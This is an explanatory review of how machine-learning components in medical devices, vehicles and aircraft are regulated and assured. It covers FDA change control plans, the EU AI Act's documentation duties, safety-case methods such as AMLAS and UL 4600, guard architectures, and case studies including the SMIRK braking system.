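Fibresolve is software that helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans before resorting to a biopsy. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change control plan. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the manufacturer, compare the first version with a second developed under that plan.

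The first version used only the scan. The second adds another network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it uses the first version if those data are missing. The plan required sensitivity above 30% and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears) above 80%. The second version also had to score no more than 10 percentage points below the first on either measure.

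| Result in the same 300 patients | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity (83 patients with the disease) | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity (217 patients without it) | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The 30% limit was stricter than it looks, because with 83 patients a company needs about 33 correct detections to show at the usual 5% significance level that sensitivity exceeds 30%. The first version found 34, so the second could find only one fewer and still meet the limit. It found 37, and the interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 percentage points, well inside the margin.

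The update met these safety limits, but the improvement was small. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and the published totals imply that the new one was right about eight of them, which could easily be luck (p = 0.11). Among patients whose lung capacity was still good, both versions found only 11.8% of cases. A limit on average sensitivity gives a maker little reason to improve detection in such a group.

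The choice of test patients is a weakness. Using the same 300 people for both versions makes the comparison precise, but each further version tested on them would make the results less trustworthy, as with any reused test set. The patients also came from registries and trials that ran between 2005 and 2018. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain in their plans how newer data will supplement or replace older data, because scanners, patients and treatments change.

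### Changes that fall outside a plan

The FDA's guidance gives hypothetical examples of changes on both sides of the line.

| Device | Inside the plan | Outside the plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the stated minimum | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
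| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with one condition, at certain sites | The same retraining, judged against a different reference standard |
| Feeding-tube checker for chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |

The monitor's second change is a good example of a decision that emerged late. The company retrained the model to improve its sensitivity and then noticed that the model could warn of instability in advance. Nobody had planned this ability or a test for it, so the company needs a new application before advertising it.

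The ventilator example is the most useful for a certifier. The company made the change it had listed, but it couldn't follow the protocol and determined the correct answers differently. The FDA treats this as a departure from the plan that requires a new application. A developer therefore can't quietly change a labelling rule to make a retrained model pass, at least if the plan described the rule precisely enough.

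### How many devices have a plan

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted predetermined change control plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). Fifteen of the 28 devices were for radiology, four for neurology and three for anaesthesiology. The newest study, *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), concluded that most makers of AI devices have no plan and called this a "missed opportunity", according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

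That judgment may be too harsh, since a company that doesn't intend to retrain its model has no use for a plan. Plans are optional, as an FDA official reminded makers in RAPS's *Experts*, a report from a regulatory affairs conference, though they can reduce the number of further applications. The counts also don't show how many companies have made a change under their plans. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reported, when only about three dozen authorisations had plans, that it was hard to tell whether the plans saved any time.

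The FDA's guidance on plans for later design changes is final, but its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life came out as a draft in 2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. The draft covers what applicants should tell the agency about a model's data, development and monitoring, so it deals with the original design choices.

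### What the AI Act requires developers to record

The AI Act applies its main technical requirements only to systems it classes as high-risk, which include most AI in medical devices that need a notified body's approval. Article 10 requires developers to manage their design choices and how they collect, label and clean data. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, and look for biases and gaps. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose.

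Annex IV lists the contents of the technical file that the developer prepares for authorities and notified bodies. The list includes the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system is designed to optimise, and any trade-offs made to comply with the Act. The table applies both provisions to an imaginary network that screens photographs of the retina.

| Choice | Where the Act asks for it | What the file might contain |
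| --- | --- | --- |
| What the loss function penalises | Annex IV | A missed severe case counts ten times as much as a needless referral |
| Which photographs to use | Article 10 and Annex IV | Four types of camera at six hospitals |
| How to grade an unclear photograph | Article 10 and Annex IV | Two doctors grade it and a third settles disagreements |
| Which photographs to delete | Article 10 and Annex IV | The blurred 3%, many from patients with cataracts |
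| What the labels stand for | Article 10 | A grade from a photograph is assumed to match a full eye examination |
| Which patients are missing | Article 10 | Few people under 30 |
| How many models the team tried | Nowhere explicitly | Possibly visible from the test reports |

A notified body that reads the entry about the deleted photographs can ask what the network does with a patient who has cataracts, even though the test set contains hardly any such patients. Without the entry, the reviewer would see only a good test score.

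Annex IV also requires test logs and dated, signed test reports. A reviewer could use the dates to check whether a target changed after a disappointing result. The reviewer might also learn from the reports how many models the team tried on the test set, but the Act doesn't require developers to state that number.

A bigger weakness is that nothing in Annex IV makes developers record the reason for each decision when they take it. They must complete the file before they sell the system, but a company could assemble all of it in the last month. It would then have to reconstruct its reasons, and the people who wrote the labelling rules may have left.

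Small companies will also be able to use a shorter form, which the European Commission still has to write. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, extends this option from small and medium-sized firms to somewhat larger ones, and notified bodies must accept the form. If the form leaves out the reasons for design choices, many medical AI companies could avoid recording them in full.

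### Planned and substantial modifications in Europe

Article 3 of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after release that the developer did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new assessment after any such change. It exempts changes that the developer of a continually learning system determined in advance and described in the Annex IV file.

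Most medical AI doesn't change between releases, so that exemption's wording doesn't fit it well. The definition in Article 3 probably leads to the same result, because it excludes any planned change. Retraining the intensive-care monitor would therefore need no new assessment under the Act if its maker had described the retraining beforehand. Extending the monitor to predict instability before it begins would probably need one, as in the United States.

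The Act gives much less detail than the FDA about what a plan must contain. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how precisely developers must define the permitted changes, and describes the FDA's plan as the most developed model to follow. Regulators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom agreed on common principles for such plans in 2023.

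European medical-device law has its own test for significant changes and no equivalent of a change control plan, so a planned retraining could satisfy the AI Act and still require a new assessment of the device. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the cost and paperwork often lead makers to sell devices with models that never change. The proposed reform would add change control plans to medical-device law, which would remove much of this conflict.

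### Which products the Act reaches, and when

The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A of its Annex I, such as medical devices, and the body that assesses the device also checks compliance with them. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, such as aircraft and cars. Instead, EU legislators and agencies must take its requirements into account when they write rules for those industries.

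The 2026 amendments entered into force on 27 July, as THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) confirms. They postponed the high-risk duties and moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

| Product | How the Act's requirements reach it | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical devices | Directly, within the device's own assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Through additions to the EU's Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
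| Civil aircraft | Through aviation rules, beginning with EASA's NPA 2025-07 | None set |
| Cars | Through vehicle-approval rules | None set |

The high-risk duties for medical devices were originally due to apply from August 2027. A separate group of systems, which the Act lists by use rather than as parts of a regulated product, must comply from 2 December 2027. As of December 2026, therefore, no medical-device maker has to meet the Article 10 or Annex IV requirements yet.

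The Commission may also narrow some duties before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, it must identify cases in which existing product law already gives equal protection, and it may limit the Act's requirements in those cases, including those on data and documentation. This would be reasonable where both laws require the same record. But a general duty to document a device's design does not replace a specific duty to explain its labelling rules.

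A further exemption lets a company keep selling a device without meeting the new duties if it lawfully sold at least one unit before the deadline and makes no significant change to the design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) A device launched in July 2028 could stay on the market for years without an Annex IV file. Makers also have a reason to leave an ageing model unchanged, since a major retraining might end the exemption.

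### The missing standards

The Act states its requirements in general terms, such as "sufficiently representative", and leaves the details to harmonised standards. These are European standards that the EU has officially recognised, and a developer who follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Without them, each company and notified body has to decide for itself what the general terms require, such as how many patients under 30 the data must include.

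The European Union gave the late arrival of these standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. EUROGIP, a French workplace-safety organisation, reported that as of mid-2026 no harmonised standards on AI were available under the Machinery Regulation either. Machinery makers may rely on the AI Act standards, once those exist, until there are some under the Machinery Regulation.

Notified bodies that already assess medical devices can check whether devices meet the AI Act's requirements if they have shown the necessary competence, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. If the standards are late again, these bodies may have to judge the first Annex IV files with little common guidance.

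### Changes and side effects that nobody foresaw

Critics object that a plan can cover only the changes its authors thought of. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* makes this point about innovative devices, whose makers often can't predict when they apply what they will want to change. The FDA's own example of the intensive-care monitor supports the objection, because the monitor's ability to predict instability was unexpected.

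Manufacturers conclude that plans should be broader. BioWorld reported that two American trade associations criticized the limits on the scope of changes in the FDA's August 2024 draft guidance, which covered plans for all kinds of device. The FDA says in its AI guidance that most changes to a device's approved use would be difficult for it to assess in advance. A company can still apply through the ordinary process for a change it didn't foresee, or ask to amend its plan, and the agency will focus on what is new.

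The FDA has the better argument on safety, because an unforeseen change receives more scrutiny than a planned one. But patients may have to use an outdated model while its maker prepares an application, which can also be dangerous if hospitals or patients have changed since the model was trained. Broader plans would reduce this delay only by asking the agency to approve changes it can't yet test.

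Unforeseen side effects of a planned change are a more serious problem. Suppose that 100 of the monitor's 1,000 test episodes involve patients with pacemakers, and that all 15 additional misses fall among them. Sensitivity drops by 15 points in this group but by only 1.5 points overall, so the new version still passes. It would fail only if someone had thought to set a separate limit for patients with pacemakers in the plan.

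Adding equipment can have similar effects. D'Amour and colleagues trained retinal networks that performed almost equally well on familiar cameras but differed on a new one. A plan that admitted any camera with a high enough resolution would be unsafe for such a network. The FDA's skin-lesion example has a much better safeguard, because the company must also show that the software works as well on each new phone.

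Companies can partly prepare for unexpected problems. The FDA suggests that their plans explain how they will detect a drop in performance in some group of patients, how they will respond, and when they will return to the previous version. As with cars, though, monitoring reveals a problem only after release, and a hospital may not notice that an alarm failed to sound.

Software may soon choose some of the changes as well. Developers increasingly use a language model as a judge, which grades another system's answers and helps select the next version. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA asked how to evaluate a machine that supervises another, but did not say what evidence a change selected by a judge needs. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the agency's guidance on plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges, and proposes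 that makers have these changes evaluated clinically and independently of the judge. This is sensible because a model selected for scoring well with a judge may have learned the judge's mistakes.

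## Safety cases and protective architectures

A change control plan or an Annex IV file shows a reviewer which choices a developer made and which tests the model passed, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the product is safe enough. A safety case is a written argument that it is. It doesn't need a complete specification, because developers can use any evidence that supports the conclusion. Developers can also design the system so that its safety depends as little as possible on the learned component.

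### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses this common definition. The new United Nations rules for automated driving require a safety case.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector finds at least 99% of pedestrians". Evidence, such as a test result, establishes trustworthy facts. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

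The evidence for the imaginary pedestrian detector might be its score of 99.5%. That score supports the claim only if the test images resemble real streets, the developers didn't use them to choose the model, and the labels include everyone the car might hit. Each of these conditions is a claim that needs its own evidence. The last is false because the labelling rule leaves out people who are more than 80% hidden. A reviewer could easily overlook that rule in a test report, but would have a good chance of finding it when checking the claim about labels.

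Lee and colleagues note that traditional safety cases assume a system built to a precise specification, so the argument changes little until the next redesign. They focus mainly on generative AI, whose abilities developers discover after training. A retrained detector raises the same problem on a smaller scale, and its safety case also needs updating with each new model.

### The six stages of AMLAS

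AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety case while developing a learned component. Each stage has an argument template with blanks for the developers to fill in. The journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the method with a network that finds stop signs for a self-driving car in Britain.

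The first stage, safety scoping, establishes what the car needs from the component, regardless of the component's technology. When a stop sign is within 80 metres on the car's path, the component must detect it in 95% of video frames and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, this allows nearly 18 false detections a minute, so the limit is safe only if the car waits for several detections before it brakes. The template therefore includes a description of the rest of the system.

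In the second stage, developers translate these needs into measures for a model. The example requires an average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. Developers must justify this number against the original requirements, and a reviewer should reject it because a detector that found only 90% of the signs and made no false detections could score 0.90 but would fail the 95% requirement. The model must also reach its score in different levels of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and with hidden or damaged signs. The settings listed for these six conditions give 1,728 combinations.

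In the third stage, developers set requirements for the data's relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, explain why these requirements are sufficient, and log how they collected and altered the images. In the example, the images were taken in Germany with a different camera from the car's. The team argues that the two cameras perform comparably and says it will remove signs not used in Britain.

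A reviewer could challenge both reasons. A new camera can expose hidden weaknesses, as it did in the retinal networks. Most roadside signs in the images will be on the opposite side from British ones, because Germans drive on the right. The team also merges several rare wildlife warnings into one class to balance the data. The network then cannot tell those warnings apart, so the safety engineers should check whether the car needs to distinguish them.

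The fourth stage deals most directly with design decisions. Developers keep a log of each choice of model structure, training method and settings, with the reasons. The team in the example chooses YOLO, a widely used object detector, because others have used it for driving. The team starts from the weights of a network trained for an autonomous truck because the scenes are similar. Many of the resulting models meet the requirements, so the team weighs missed signs against false detections and records why it chose one model. Developers may make choices for cost or speed, but they must show that these choices don't compromise safety.

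Verification, the fifth stage, must be independent of development and use data that the developers have not used. The data deliberately include many difficult cases, such as half-hidden signs in fog and poor light. This helps to expose weaknesses, but the team needs the pass rate on a representative sample to estimate how often the network will fail on ordinary roads.

Testers can also use a tool called DeepCert to calculate a fog level below which the network's classification of each image in the verification set provably stays the same. The proof covers only those images, and it applies to real fog only as far as the tool's model of fog is realistic.

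In the sixth stage, the team installs the model on the car's computer and repeats the verification, because compressing the model may have made it less accurate. The team also plans how to monitor the model in use and what the car will do if the model stops meeting its requirements.

### Returning to earlier stages

Findings at any stage can send developers back to an earlier one. If the network fails in fog, the team may revise its robustness requirements and collect more foggy images. Paterson and colleagues also describe software for diagnosing prostate cancer in which a hazard nobody had identified during design emerged in clinical use. The software could classify a case correctly but mark too little tissue on its map, so the team reopened the hazard analysis from the first stage.

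These loops make late-emerging decisions a normal part of the safety case, but they also create two risks. A team could respond to a failure in fog by weakening the requirement, or it could keep testing retrained models on the same verification data. Paterson and colleagues don't say when developers should replace those data.

Researchers have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system, the open-source braking system SMIRK, and software that recommends sepsis treatment. The sepsis team found the first two stages hardest because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counts as unsafe treatment. These applications show that teams can use the method, but Paterson and colleagues don't compare products developed with and without it. They also list as open questions how to define precise safety measures and how to justify data requirements.

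### UL 4600

UL 4600 is an American standard for judging the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. The current edition (UL, 2023) lists topics called prompt elements, including inaccurate, incomplete or biased training data. Developers must consider every prompt element and argue that the risk is acceptable.

The UL standard leaves most design decisions to developers. "We're not standardizing the product," Phil Koopman, a main contributor to the text, told Mobility Engineering in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The standard requires some documents, such as a log of hazards, but it doesn't require a particular design process, so developers need not follow the V model. It also doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

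Developers can exclude a condition from the operational design domain, but they must argue that the exclusion is safe. UL gives the example of a vehicle that isn't meant to drive in snow. Snow may still fall unexpectedly during a trip, so the developers have to argue that the vehicle can stop in its lane, and provide evidence that this will happen rarely enough for the risk to be acceptable. A team that discovers late in training that its network can't handle snow can therefore narrow the domain, but has to add these claims to its safety case.

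Because of this flexibility, much depends on the assessor. According to the unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor must be independent but may work for the same company as the developers, and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Experts within the development team assess the technical substance. Two companies could therefore accept very different levels of risk and both conform to the standard.

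### Confirmation bias and the search for defeaters

People who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the product is safe, so they may overlook evidence against it. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) warns that review can become superficial and create false confidence. It also cites research that partly attributes several aviation incidents to flawed safety cases.

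One remedy is to search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false. For example, an uncalibrated battery monitor would defeat the claim that a drone has enough charge for a flight. Gohar and colleagues collected defeaters from six published safety arguments and sorted them into seven categories, including faulty logic, problems in the operating environment and invalid evidence. In the stop-sign example, the camera argument would be a good place to look for invalid evidence.

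Rushby and colleagues, whom Gohar and colleagues quote, think such a search "may be an effective way to probe an assurance case". There is still little evidence for this. Six arguments are a small sample, and Gohar and colleagues tried their categories on a safety case they were writing themselves. A checklist drawn from old cases may also miss new kinds of failure. It would probably help to give the search to people who didn't write the case and have no stake in its approval.

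### Confidence as a number

A safety case need not include an estimate of how likely its conclusion is to be true, and small doubts about its claims add up. If the conclusion depends on 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 36%.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) expresses confidence as a probability and combines it with test results. If testers know nothing else about a system, *n* hours without a failure give only about even odds of another *n* failure-free hours. If they already have a strong argument that the system has no dangerous faults, the same test makes another 10*n* likely.

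A simplified calculation shows why. Let *c* be the probability, based on the argument, that the system has no dangerous faults. If it does have some, let it fail at a constant rate *p* per hour. After *n* hours without a failure, the chance of another *m* is

(*c* + (1 − *c*) × e⁻ᵖ⁽ⁿ⁺ᵐ⁾) / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × e⁻ᵖⁿ)

With *c* = 0.95 and *m* = 10*n*, this is at least 96% for any value of *p*. With *c* = 0.5, it can be as low as 60%. The result therefore depends mainly on *c*, which is a judgment. For conventional software, developers can justify a high *c* by understanding almost completely how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning, so developers may have no good basis for a high *c*.

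### Arguments written after the design

A team can also finish its design first and then write a safety argument to fit it. The evidence still has value, since a test on fresh data is equally informative no matter when the team writes it up, but the team can choose its claims to match the results. For instance, if nobody collected foggy images, it is easier at that point to drop fog from the claim than to collect them.

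AMLAS is meant to prevent safety arguments from being written after development by having safety engineers build them in parallel with it. A reviewer can check that they did so only if the development logs have reliable dates. UL 4600 offers some protection even when the argument is written late, since a team that excludes fog from the system's operating conditions must still argue that the exclusion is safe.

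### Simple guards

AMLAS is meant to justify trust in the learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to trust it as little as possible and add a simpler component, called a guard or monitor, that can override it. The incubator's temperature alarm works similarly. Its designers didn't need to know how the thermostat might fail, because they could state the safe temperature range.

The same approach works for a learned component if a simple check can recognise an unsafe output. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays within permitted airspace. A conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the drone starts to leave. The developers could retrain the drone's networks without changing this part of the safety case.

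A guard also makes testing more practical. Suppose a network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the guard fails to stop one such command in 10,000. The combined rate is then 10⁻⁷ per hour. Confirming that rate directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 30 million failure-free hours. Confirming the two parts separately would take about 3,000 hours for the network and 30,000 trials for the guard, with at least 90% confidence in the combined result. The trials must use the kinds of dangerous command that the network produces, because the guard may be worst at stopping those.

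The system also needs a safe fallback for when the guard intervenes. Nuclear plants usually have an operating control system, a second system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and an emergency shutdown system. The second system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive. Finding a fallback is harder for an aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that guards and fallbacks add complexity and can create hazards of their own.

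Designers can sometimes change the product to make a simple guard possible. For example, a driverless shuttle bus with its own track doesn't need sophisticated perception, because it doesn't have to recognise other traffic.

### Safety nets for neural networks

A safety net is even stronger protection, because it corrects every known error. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* studies safety nets for software that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. The full decision tables for the next generation of this software need at least 4 gigabytes of memory, but a current flight computer has about 512 megabytes. A neural network can compress the tables, but it gets some entries wrong.

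The paper tested two simplified systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. On average, their networks gave the right advice at 99.65% and 97.77% of the points in the original tables. A small correction table stores the right advice for the remaining points, about 7,500 and 810,000 respectively. The system checks the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

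The developers trained and tested the networks on the same data, which is legitimate here because the data include every case the guarantee covers. They also compared design choices such as the number and width of layers. These choices changed the size of the correction table but not the correctness of the advice, so even a poor network would remain certifiable. An unrecorded choice of training settings could be dangerous in a pedestrian detector, but here it would only make the system use more memory than necessary.

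In flight, the system rounds every situation to the nearest point in the table. In the turning system's table, bearings to the other aircraft are 9 degrees apart on average. Developers would still have to show that advice for the nearest point is safe for the aircraft's actual position.

The evidence that the safety nets save memory is also weak. The paper compares its two safety nets, which take up about 5 and 223 megabytes, with the 4 gigabytes needed for the real system, but they cover simplified systems with only about 2.2 million and 36 million points. A lookup table storing the right advice at one byte per point would take about 2 and 35 megabytes and give the same answers without a neural network. A network might still save memory in the real system, where a single part could have over a billion points, but the paper didn't test one on a part that large.

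### Input checks

If nobody can list the right answers, developers can at least check whether an input resembles the model's training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews methods for doing this and uses traffic signs to distinguish several gaps in what a network has learned. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. A network may also fail to learn a sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

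The last gap is a harmful side effect of a design choice. An input check may miss it because the sign looks just like the training images. A check based only on the written domain, such as a rain sensor, would also miss the rare sign.

Checks that flag unfamiliar images can also raise too many false alarms. Suppose one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a check flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 1% of ordinary ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. A car that stopped at every alarm would be unusable, so developers have to raise the threshold or wait for several alarms in a row. Both changes make the check more likely to miss real problems.

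### Why perception is hard to guard

A guard can check a planned manoeuvre against the car's internal picture of its surroundings and, for example, reject a path that would hit a pedestrian. But that picture usually comes from the learned perception system, so if the system misses a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path through them. To catch the error, the guard would have to detect the pedestrian itself, which is the task that nobody could fully specify.

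Radar with automatic braking offers partial protection, because it can detect an obstacle without knowing what it is. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that forward collisions are only one of many hazards. They cite American tests in which existing braking systems helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with sideways collisions at junctions. Radar also can't read stop signs. A stored map could list the permanent ones, but not temporary signs that road workers have just put up.

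Developers could use a second learned system as the guard, preferably one with a different design and different training data. If each system missed one pedestrian in 10,000 and their errors were independent, both would miss only one in 100 million. But some pedestrians are hard to see, so both systems may miss them. If the second system missed a tenth of the pedestrians that the first one missed, the combined rate would be one in 100,000, which is a thousand times higher. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to prove that such errors are independent.

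They compare several arrangements for a self-driving car, including these:

| Arrangement | Can developers assure its safety? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned perception and planning alone | No | Everything depends on the networks |
| The same, with a conventional emergency guard | Yes, if the guard covers every hazard | Abrupt interventions and false alarms |
| A guard that checks plans against the learned picture | No | It can't see a person who is missing from the picture |
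| Two different perception systems that build one picture, with a guard on plans | Weakly | Both systems may miss the same person |
| The same, with a conventional emergency guard | Yes, if the emergency guard covers every hazard | Interventions are rarer but still abrupt |

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using several emergency guards, each designed for a narrow situation. A guard that uses radar and braking might suit slow traffic, while a motorway needs one that senses further ahead and reduces speed earlier. Another component must then recognise the situation and select the right guard. They think this task may be simple enough to do without machine learning.

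Even a partial guard can justify easing the requirements on the learned component. Hawkins and colleagues say that developers may set less demanding ones where a conventional component provides redundancy. For the pedestrian detector, radar braking could justify a lower target for people standing in the open directly ahead. It would be a poor reason to lower the target for people behind a parked van, which may hide them from the radar too.

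## Trial certifications and first approvals

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a real emergency braking system much like the imaginary pedestrian detector. The researchers built it with Swedish companies and used AMLAS for the safety case. They published the code, the images and the whole safety argument, so outsiders can follow decisions that companies normally keep private.

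Three other aviation projects have less public documentation: a runway sign reader, a cruise-altitude adviser and a helicopter weight estimator. Of the four projects, only the altitude adviser is known to have obtained a regulator's agreement.

### SMIRK

SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When an object is less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian, and if it does, the car brakes at full power. A second network, the anomaly detector, compares the object with the training images and blocks the braking if the object differs too much from them. The operating conditions are limited to a country road in daylight, with a single person or object in view.

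The team's hazard analysis found two dangers. The car might miss a pedestrian, though the driver could still brake. It might also brake unnecessarily, which can be fatal and which the driver cannot counteract. The team took most of its numerical limits for both dangers from earlier research on pedestrian detection.

Those limits left most of the design open. The team chose YOLOv5s, a small version of a common object detector, because its makers' published figures showed a good balance of speed and accuracy. It set the confidence threshold at 0.448 because that gave one false detection per 1,000 images on the validation data. To pick the best model, the team replaced the software's default score, which depends mostly on how tightly the network draws its boxes, with a simpler one that would be easier to explain in a safety case.

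The images came from the simulator, whose catalogue contained eight human figures. The team used three for development, two for internal tests, and three for final verification: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The network had therefore processed no images of a child or a construction worker before engineers from a different company tested it.

The project's records show what changed and when, down to individual file edits. They contain much less information about who made each decision, because the companies feared legal liability and the project removed most traces of each partner's contribution. A certifier with a question about a threshold might not know whom to ask.

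The table gives the verification results for the detector alone and with the anomaly detector switched on.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

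Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets all its requirements, but the last row doesn't support this. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, while the test allowed 3%. The result falls between the two, so the system passed the test but missed the written requirement. A reviewer comparing the two documents should have caught the mismatch, whichever number is wrong.

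The engineers then tested the complete braking system. They picked 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions, covering every pair of conditions. The car braked at the first opportunity in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two, because there was too little room to stop. In one, a person 20 metres away was running towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had barely slowed when it hit them. The car did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with geometric shapes. Repeating all the scenarios with small random changes gave the same verdicts.

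Even if fifty correct reactions to pedestrians were a random sample of real encounters, they could rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

The biggest gap is the simulator, where objects appear on the road only if someone scripts them. The network therefore had to distinguish people from just spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, and it learned to do so only after the team added cylinders to the training images. Real country roads have dogs, bins and signposts, and Borg and colleagues say that how to specify such negative examples for simulated data remains an open question.

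### Following the anomaly detector

The anomaly detector is the best-documented example of a design that changed after results came in. One of the system's two main safety requirements is that the component must reject false positives that don't resemble the training data, and meeting it depends on the detector.

At first the team fed it the whole camera image. It could then detect nightfall or heavy fog, but not a cube on the road, which changed too little of the image. The team switched to the area around the detected object, tried three ways of cropping it, and kept the one that worked best.

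Validation then showed that the detector couldn't reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, which Borg and colleagues blame on a shortage of close-up training images. The team compared using the detector at all distances with using it only beyond 10, 20 or 30 metres. It was most accurate beyond 30 metres, but that limit would have left a large area unchecked, so the team chose 10 metres.

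This is effectively a derived requirement, though it was not labelled as one. The team recorded the decision and its reason in both the component's specification and a log of erroneous behaviour, but left the safety requirement unchanged, with no minimum distance.

Once the detector has rejected an object, the object stays rejected as it comes closer. But a ball that rolls out 8 metres ahead never goes through the check, so if the pedestrian network mistakes it for a person, the car brakes unnecessarily. The test plan didn't require a scenario inside this gap because it counted everything nearer than 25 metres as "close". Making more close-up images in a simulator would have taken little work and might have removed the need for the exception.

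After a first version of SMIRK was running, reviewers from the partner organisations inspected the requirements document, and the team added two more requirements, that the network recognise pedestrians whatever their size and whatever their appearance. Because of the size requirement, the engineers reported results for children separately. The network did worse on children than on adults overall, but nearly all of its false detections were more than 80 metres away, outside the required range. Within 50 metres, it missed children in 0.81% of images.

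The appearance requirement should have been checked the same way. Switching on the anomaly detector added 2,762 misses in the verification data, all within 50 metres. According to the published counts, 2,546 of these were in images of men, and the only man in the verification data was the construction worker. That works out to a miss in 8% to 9% of his images within 50 metres, above the 7% limit, but the average over all three figures does not show this.

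The likely explanation is that the road worker's clothes looked unlike the casual and business clothes in the training images. The safeguard meant to prevent needless braking also prevented braking for him. The detector alone missed him in fewer than 0.1% of images, so the problem would not have existed without the safeguard.

The system tests offer some reassurance because the car braked at once in all four scenarios with the worker. But four scenarios can easily miss a fault that affects less than a tenth of the images. The obvious fix is to add people in work clothes to the development data, but the team would then need a new figure for verification.

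### A runway sign reader at level D

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) argues that a neural network can already meet all of DO-178C's objectives for level D, the lowest level that has objectives.

Dmitriev and colleagues' argument depends on the standard's distinction between high-level requirements, which describe what a program must do, and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements because it consists of simple arithmetic that a programmer can turn directly into code. Nobody can trace the network's weights to the high-level requirements, but level D does not require this because the objectives for low-level requirements apply only at level C and above. The objectives for structural coverage also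 start at level C.

The reasoning is sound, but it mostly avoids the traceability problem rather than solving it. The standard requires less evidence at level D because a failure would do less harm.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel then tried this on a hypothetical product in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*. They built a network that finds airport signs in camera images and considered three uses for it. The same network would be level D if it read signs aloud to a taxiing pilot, because the pilot can still see them. It would be level C if it braked automatically at a "do not enter" sign, and level A or B if it guided an aircraft with no pilot.

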